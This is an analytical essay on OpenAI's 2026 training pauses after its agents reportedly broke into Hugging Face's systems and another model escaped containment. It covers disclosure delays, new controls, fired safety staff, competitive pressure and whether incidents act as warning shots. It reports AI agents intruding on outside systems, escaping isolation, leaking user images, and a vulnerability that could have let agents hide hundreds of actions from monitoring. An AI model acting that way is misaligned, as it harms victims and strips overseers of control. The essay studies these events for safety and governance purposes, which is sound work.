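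Three days before the restart, OpenAI had set a higher standard for itself in a paper. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, states that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the framework, so the October restart probably did not have to meet the new standard in full.

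### How long the public waited to find out

OpenAI told the public about most of these events only after some delay.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff saw agents using the message board and the internet | Late May | 26 August | About 3 months |
| Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's computers | From 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| The first training pause began | Late July | 18 August | About 3 weeks |
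| A second model escaped | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |
| Training resumed | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

OpenAI had good reasons for part of the delay. It did not know in mid-July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and publishing details of a security flaw before fixing it can help attackers. The delay in announcing the restart is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI could have announced it without describing any flaw. For three weeks in October, outsiders were wrong if they believed that OpenAI's most advanced training was still paused.

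Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI's later procedure does little to change that. Employees can propose an incident for disclosure, but disagreements go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

The company has still disclosed a lot. It acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, and said that its agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by late October. Its search for so many old cases suggests that it wanted to do more than protect its reputation, although it may also have expected the victims or outside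 researchers to find them.

Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The monitoring vulnerability is especially important because OpenAI relied on monitoring to catch the September escape. An agent able to hide hundreds of actions might have gone unnoticed for longer.

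### The controls by November

OpenAI published a longer account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarizes the measures. Comparing the November account with the August statement shows which reforms had lasted and which had changed.

| Control | In place by | Position on 18 November | Minimum duration |
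|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of model-written code | 18 August | In force, with further network barriers | 3 months |
| Monitoring of models that use tools | 18 August | Extended to all internal uses involving tools | 3 months |
| Pausing work after a serious alert | 26 August, by staff within 30 minutes | Automatic if a research model reaches the internet | 12 weeks |
| Training without live internet access | 1 October | In force | 7 weeks |
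| Control Room, a system for stopping models | 9 November | In force | 9 days |

OpenAI also requires models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and again before public release. Employees first use a model under close monitoring, and OpenAI examines the resulting alerts before release. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

None of the August controls in the table had weakened by November, and two had become stricter. The change to the pause rule is the most promising for making caution last. In August, the rule relied on tired or busy people, who might have grown used to false alarms, to make a judgement within half an hour. By November, training paused automatically if a model reached the internet.

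Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 9 November, follows the same logic. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from frontier research models also stops. Neglecting the system would therefore interrupt OpenAI's own research, which gives managers a daily reason to maintain it. They could still remove it deliberately, for example if frequent false stops made training much slower.

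The November account comes from OpenAI and does not show what was happening in December. OpenAI had not announced the withdrawal of any of these controls by early December, but it could have narrowed a monitor's coverage or raised an alert threshold without saying so. Each control is best treated as a censored case, with the duration shown as a minimum. OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

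### The largest run and the Astra models

The longest slowdown may have been the hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run. The run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI said it needed more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and accept human oversight. On 23 October the company said it had resumed training its most advanced models. That could include the largest run, or only the work it had stopped in September. No clear restart date is public, so the hold counts as censored from late August, meaning that it lasted at least until then but its full length is unknown.

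OpenAI also held back finished models, delaying GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Unlike a training pause, this delay meant giving up sales of a model the company had already paid to develop. EconoTimes reports the delay but not how long it lasted.

A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by early December. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the same level that had helped slow the company's work in August. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute support the rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reports that the model broke through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the model's safeguards off and no active defenders.

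The release does not by itself show that OpenAI had lowered its standards. The company had said in August that safeguards must keep ahead of capability, and by November it had many more safeguards. But it was now selling a product with a Critical rating, which it had earlier treated as a reason to slow down. Whether that change was justified depends on how well the safeguards work outside a test, which the company's own description cannot establish.

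### The safety staff who left

On 1 October, the day training resumed, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). No public evidence links the dismissals to the restart.

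The three fired researchers denied mishandling information in an open letter on 8 October. They wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers answered that working with outside safety groups had been part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

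Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their managers had allowed. A company that has just suffered several security failures has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information. Still, the firings could weaken OpenAI's reforms even if they were justified, because new escalation rules help only if employees believe it is safe to use them. In May, staff saw the warning signs of the July intrusion, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

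Around the same time, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. By Broekema's reasoning about staff turnover, losing four safety specialists within about three months of the July incident is a setback, whatever their reasons for leaving. But four people are a small part of a large company, and the automatic controls do not depend on them.

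### What other laboratories did

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to check their records. Meta and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, soon reported security breaches during tests of their models, according to digit.fyi. The UK AI Security Institute also found that models had broken through security measures in its tests. It is unclear whether Google found anything similar or changed its practices in response.

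These disclosures suggest that the July intrusion came partly from a weakness common to the industry, although OpenAI's case appears to have been the most serious. They also make it harder to measure the intrusion's effect on OpenAI by comparing the company with its rivals Anthropic and Meta, which may have tightened their own controls after July.

Neither is known to have stopped training. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) later gave that position some support. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July. But it attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards, so the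 reassurance weakens as the models improve.

OpenAI said the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards and that it would act alone until then. It was at a disadvantage at the time because it had slowed down while rivals kept releasing models.

### Two readings of the same record

A sympathetic observer would say that OpenAI paused twice without a regulator ordering it to, accepted delays to its main research, and resumed with stricter controls each time. The second pause supports this view more strongly. The September escape caused little known harm, and OpenAI could have closed one gap and carried on, but it stopped its best models, searched for other gaps and found several.

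The two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, together about a fifth of the 121 days between 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and 18 November. The first set of fixes failed within two months of the July incident. OpenAI chose the tests for restarting training, judged the results itself, and did not announce the second restart for three weeks.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The record up to November favours the sympathetic reading if the pauses are judged by the controls they produced rather than by their length. The weakest part of that case is the evidence that the controls work.

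A rough calculation shows how little time has passed. About 45 days separated the end of the first pause from the September escape. Suppose that escapes under the August controls happened at random, on average once every 45 days. By the formula used for Cruise's cars, OpenAI would need about 135 days without an escape to show with 95% confidence that its new controls had reduced the rate. Counting from 1 October, that period ends in mid-February 2027. Even if no model escaped between the restart and 5 December, the chance of such a quiet spell under the old rate would be

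e^(−65/45) ≈ 0.24

A rate estimated from a single escape is very unreliable, and better monitoring changes how many escapes are detected. Accounting for both would require a longer period without a known escape.

The survival of the controls so far is also weak evidence that they will last. Nine of the eleven content measures examined earlier lasted longer than four months, and companies later dropped most of those nine. Three months is too short to tell whether a reform will last or fade in its second or third year.

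The record also does not yet show what OpenAI would do without outside pressure. Journalists, METR, Transluce and the organizations its agents had attacked were watching the company throughout these months, and California sued it in November. The view that incidents leave lasting change and the view that enforcement sustains caution both predict strict controls in such a period. Their predictions will differ only when the scrutiny eases, or when the controls delay a model that OpenAI badly wants to release.

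## Whether competition ends a slowdown early

A company is usually most eager for a new model when a rival has just released one better than its own. Customers can switch, researchers may prefer to work with the newest systems, and investors may put their money elsewhere. A company that slows down alone therefore has a reason to end the slowdown early, even if its managers remember the incident well and regulators are still watching.

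Many people in the industry accept this argument. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed a statement on pacing AI in July 2026 acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that does so alone risks losing to the rest.

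### What another week of pause is worth

Suppose a company decides each week whether to extend a pause. Let R be the part of the risk of another incident that more safety work could still remove, and q the share of R that a week's work removes. Let L be what another incident would cost the company, and c the cost of a week's delay. Another week is worthwhile while

q · R · L > c

The numbers in this example are invented. A company starts with R at 50%, and each week of work cuts R by a fifth. Another incident would cost the company $2 billion, and each week of delay costs $60 million. The first week of the pause is worth 0.2 · 0.5 · $2 billion = $200 million. The value then falls by a fifth each week, to about $66 million in the sixth week and $52 million in the seventh, so the company restarts after six weeks.

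| What changes | Length of pause | R at restart |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 weeks | 13% |
| A rival's release after week 2 doubles the cost of delay | 3 weeks | 26% |
| A better fix after week 2 halves the remaining risk | 3 weeks | 13% |
| Rivals pause too, which cuts the cost of delay to $20 million | 11 weeks | 4% |
| The company must also pay for $8 billion of harm to others | 13 weeks | 3% |

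The rival's release and the better fix each halve the pause, but after the rival's release the company restarts with twice as much risk. Outsiders who know only that the pause lasted three weeks cannot tell which one shortened it.

In practice nobody knows R precisely, so managers who want to restart may persuade themselves that it is low. A rival's release gives them a stronger motive to do so.

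### What rivals released in 2026

There is little sign that a rival's release cut short either of OpenAI's pauses. The first had recently ended when Siegler (2026) wrote *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* on 19 August. He thought all the frontier AI companies had slowed down, and compared them to drivers in a race under a caution flag, who must slow down and may not overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement. If he was right, OpenAI risked little by waiting two weeks.

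On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Those seven weeks began at about the time OpenAI resumed training, so the releases could have shortened the second pause only if OpenAI had expected them.

OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind either. Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Astra.

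Chinese developers were further back. DeepSeek, one of the best known, was running a model called V4.1 Flash by early December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if OpenAI had stopped all development during its two pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, it would have lost about 14% of a six-month lead.

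Competition may have influenced what OpenAI paused more than how long it paused. In August, Altman said that he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also slowed the release of Astra. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the slowdown, and its most important new product was therefore already on sale when the second pause began.

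### Whether OpenAI lost customers

OpenAI was behind Anthropic commercially before the pauses. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion. Some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed, but the company paused. The invented $60 million for a week's delay would be about 12% of OpenAI's average weekly revenue in that quarter.

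No public figures show that customers left because of the pauses. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A training pause might even bring in some money if computers reserved for training can serve customers instead, although OpenAI's new monitoring also needs computing power.

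Anthropic's results show no sign of a rush of customers from OpenAI. Its revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, down from about 144% in the second, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). This is weak evidence, because growth usually slows as a company gets larger. The main harm to OpenAI may also come later, because according to Altman the pause affected models that were further from release.

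### Promises that depend on rivals

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, according to a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that covers the opposite case. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

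Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Outsiders could easily check only one of the four conditions, the public acknowledgement. OpenAI would judge the other three itself.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, changed more. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2024 and 2025 versions kept this commitment. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. That is close to the 30-month median for the content rules and use restrictions examined earlier.

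Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was responding to competition it expected, before any pause had made it fall behind.

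Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change as it learned. In April it added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

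The current policy still contains some commitments to delay, which depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
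| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor | None, though it would "strongly consider" pausing if its own models needed it |

So Anthropic has made no promise for the last situation, where competitive pressure is greatest. The first two commitments may matter soon. By "highly capable", Anthropic roughly means models that can dramatically accelerate AI research. In its amended S-1 securities filing of November 2026, it said it had met its threshold for such acceleration, a judgment based mainly on what it expected from future models.

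### Why a pause may cost little

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. So a company may slow down even when no written promise requires it to.

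*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The rise could have had several causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

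If Lifland is right, the delay sets Anthropic back little in the race, but it also gives society very little extra time. Its benefit then depends on what Anthropic does to improve security and alignment before January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would have hardly delayed the company at all.

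Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's experiments could matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company plans to wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. He estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Amodei (2026) also thinks that caution can attract people. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's responsible practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers.

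This account comes from one chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Business customers have reason to value reliability because they give AI agents access to their own systems. But most customers stay with a company even after a data breach, so they may care less about safety than Amodei hopes. The same inertia might keep them from leaving over a delay of a few weeks.

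An incident at one company can also put pressure on its rivals. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had all reported agents going rogue. TechSpot reports that he threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, and that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". A company that pauses has less to lose when its rivals are also under pressure to slow down. But the effect was slow in this case, since Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to slow down.

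### Attempts to slow down together

A joint pause would address the problem more directly. In the invented example, the company pauses for 11 weeks if its rivals also pause, and for six if they don't. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, calls for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

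The companies began calling for such arrangements before the July incident. In early June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading developers find a coordinated way to pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). Days later OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

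Pacing the Frontier, the statement that employees signed in July, was published on the 28th. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They were therefore asking for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed within a day or so, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

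Talk of a joint slowdown continued through the autumn. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a voluntary joint pause by OpenAI and its rivals at a staff meeting in September. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. No joint pause had been made public by early December.

Some critics doubt that AI companies mean their calls for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits.

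Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. Competitors that agree to limit production or delay products can look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sharing safety research or agreeing on common tests is probably much less legally risky than agreeing on a date before which nobody will train a larger model. But an agreement on timing would do the most to reduce what a company loses by pausing.

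Each company would also need to know that the others were complying with the agreement, because a company that kept training in secret would gain the most while its rivals were idle. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this on its own and has begun working with such evaluators.

### Talks between the United States and China

If only American companies paused, Chinese developers could catch up. Axios reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September that "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause".

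After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

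Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Neither government is known to have offered to slow training, so the talks did little to make a pause easier for American companies in 2026. The incident channel might help later, if each side learns that the other's developers have had similar failures.

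Lifland and Amodei disagree about how to deal with China. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first to show that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would coordinate with China on safety but keep export controls.

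## Whether a moderate incident is enough to change behaviour

A joint slowdown would need political support, and some people expect that support to come from a "warning shot", an AI incident that reveals a larger danger and might prompt action before that danger arrives. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 fits this description, and the months since are a first test of whether a moderate incident is enough to change behaviour.

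### Why incidents might make strict measures possible

Governments mostly act on harm that has already happened. A minister will struggle to justify the cost of restricting a profitable industry over a danger nobody has seen, but after an incident the minister can point to the harm it caused. People who put their hopes in warning shots therefore think a visible failure could lead to pauses, limits on releases and compulsory oversight. Some company leaders had asked for such evidence. Before the July incident, Amodei wrote that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but only with better evidence of an imminent and concrete danger.

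Somebody also has to prepare the measures in advance, because officials in a crisis tend to pick whatever proposal is ready and looks easy. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to a book that calls for a halt to work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), cites the Iraq war as a precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one.

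Supporters of an immediate halt have proposed criteria for a strong warning shot. They grade possible events as pass, uncertain or fail on most of these criteria. The July intrusion gets a mixed result.

| Criterion | What it requires | The July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Probably a pass |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Fail for most of the public |
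| Sudden | The shock comes all at once | Uncertain, since details emerged over months |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change | Pass for many |
| Attribution | People accept that AI caused it | Pass, since OpenAI confirmed it |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain |
| Response availability | A policy and its advocates are ready | Uncertain, since the proposals for pacing AI lacked detail |

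The low grade for impact matters most. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, led the company to shut its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol across the Southeast. The attackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but few cyberattacks have made a stronger impression on Americans. In 2015 a more sophisticated attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The July intrusion was closer to the Ukrainian case, because it alarmed specialists but didn't disrupt daily life.

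### Why an incident might change little

One objection is that companies treat each failure as a bug to patch. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts AI developers with aviation investigators, who trace a crash to its cause. When a model misbehaves, the developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. OpenAI did better in 2026, when it traced part of the problem to rewards in training. But most of the reforms it announced limit what a misbehaving model can do and do not explain why it misbehaves.

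People also tend to interpret an incident to fit what they already believe. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected replies to a Bluesky post about OpenAI's agents. Some users called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said that agents have no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about, or that the models were only repeating hacker stories from their training data. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and angry replies are a poor sample of public opinion. Still, the marketing explanation persisted into the autumn, when *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that critics accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable rules.

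Companies drew convenient lessons too. Hugging Face had defended itself with Chinese models because safeguards on the leading American ones hindered its work. Platformer reported that days later Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to promote open models for cyber defence. The alliance treated the intrusion as a reason to spread AI more widely, whereas a warning shot is supposed to cause a backlash.

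COVID-19 is the sceptics' main precedent. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done little of the preparation that experts recommend, such as monitoring wastewater and improving the air in buildings. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that research to make viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted in 2025, although many people suspected that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. The comparison is weaker on this point because researchers still dispute where the virus came from, whereas OpenAI confirmed its agents' role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

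Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* provides the most precise evidence on the sceptics' side. The institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity, and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.10% to 0.25% if a series of escalating AI incidents killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. It would rise more, to about 1%, if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

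A disaster could still change how dangerous the forecasters think AI is, even though their estimate rose only slightly. The estimate depends on both how dangerous AI is and what people do about it, so a forecaster who expected a strict worldwide response might barely change it. The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the study in April and May 2023, when an agent that could break into another company was still hypothetical, so some forecasters might answer differently now.

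### What made companies respond to earlier incidents

The AI Incident Database collects media reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database, then studied the 48 for which editors had recorded a response, reviewing 638 reports.

The editors wanted public statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledged what had happened. Only five of the 163 reports they had tagged as responses met that definition. Most of the rest recorded reactions from victims, lawmakers and others, or a comment that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. In those comments, the company often blamed somebody else. Even in the five statements that qualified, companies promised to learn from the incident without explaining what they had learned or would do differently.

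Richards and colleagues found several things that seemed to make a substantive response more likely:

- **Legal authority.** Large technology companies engaged when a regulator or an existing law covered the harm. Otherwise they mostly offered a statement or temporarily switched off a feature.
- **An organization as the victim.** Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to users, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organization.
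- **Public controversy.** After students circulated fake nude images of classmates at a New Jersey school, parents and victims pressed the school, the police and legislators until they acted.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. This second comparison reflects public anger more than company behaviour, since there was no known company to respond. The collection depends on what English-language media chose to cover, and the contrast between Microsoft's two responses is based on a single pair of cases.

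Two features of the July intrusion made a response more likely. The victim was a company, and OpenAI could hardly deny what its agents had done. OpenAI paused training twice without a regulator forcing it to, and published far more detail than any company did in those five statements. A moderate incident was therefore enough to change the behaviour of the company responsible, at least for some months, but it is much less clear that it changed anyone else's.

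### Attention in July and September

News and search data are hard to interpret as measures of public attention. The OECD says on its incident monitor page that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. Searches can also jump for no apparent reason. A rise in Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" began on 5 June 2025 and vanished on 2 August, and contributors to an online discussion, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, never found a convincing explanation. If searches rose after July 2026, the Hugging Face intrusion might not have been the cause.

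Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, set off the largest surge of attention. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios reported that his post had more than 115 million views by the next day and that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned soon afterwards with a similar warning.

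Similar warnings had attracted far less interest. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million in the first 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. Politicians also reacted faster to Coxon. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

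Sharma left Anthropic with a grave warning before the July incident, and Coxon did the same after it, seven months after Sharma. Coxon's warning reached far more people, but too much else had changed in those months to credit the incident with the difference. Lichtenberg gives more weight to the growing backlash against data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. He also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can start almost by chance and spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience does not show that his argument was better than Sharma's.

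Lichtenberg also lists the Pacing the Frontier statement of late July among the earlier warnings that had less effect. That statement came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so it should have benefited most if the intrusion alone had made the public receptive. The intrusion probably mattered more as background. When PBS published *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), it added a link to an article on AI agents hacking systems without human input. Readers who had heard about those attacks may have found Coxon easier to believe.

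### Polls before and after

Many Americans were already worried about AI before July. In the last week of June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023 and up from 37% in 2021. YouGov (2025) had also reported growing concern about human extinction.

Polls taken after the incident show high concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI down but not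 to stop it.

None of these results measures a change since July, because the earlier polls asked different questions and wording strongly affects the answers. In October 2025, 53% of adults told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). About eight months later, another poll found that only 27% of voters thought extinction likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Both polls came before the intrusion, yet their results differ by 26 points. The September poll (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026) is weak evidence of a change, since a majority had already said in 2025 that AI might destroy humanity.

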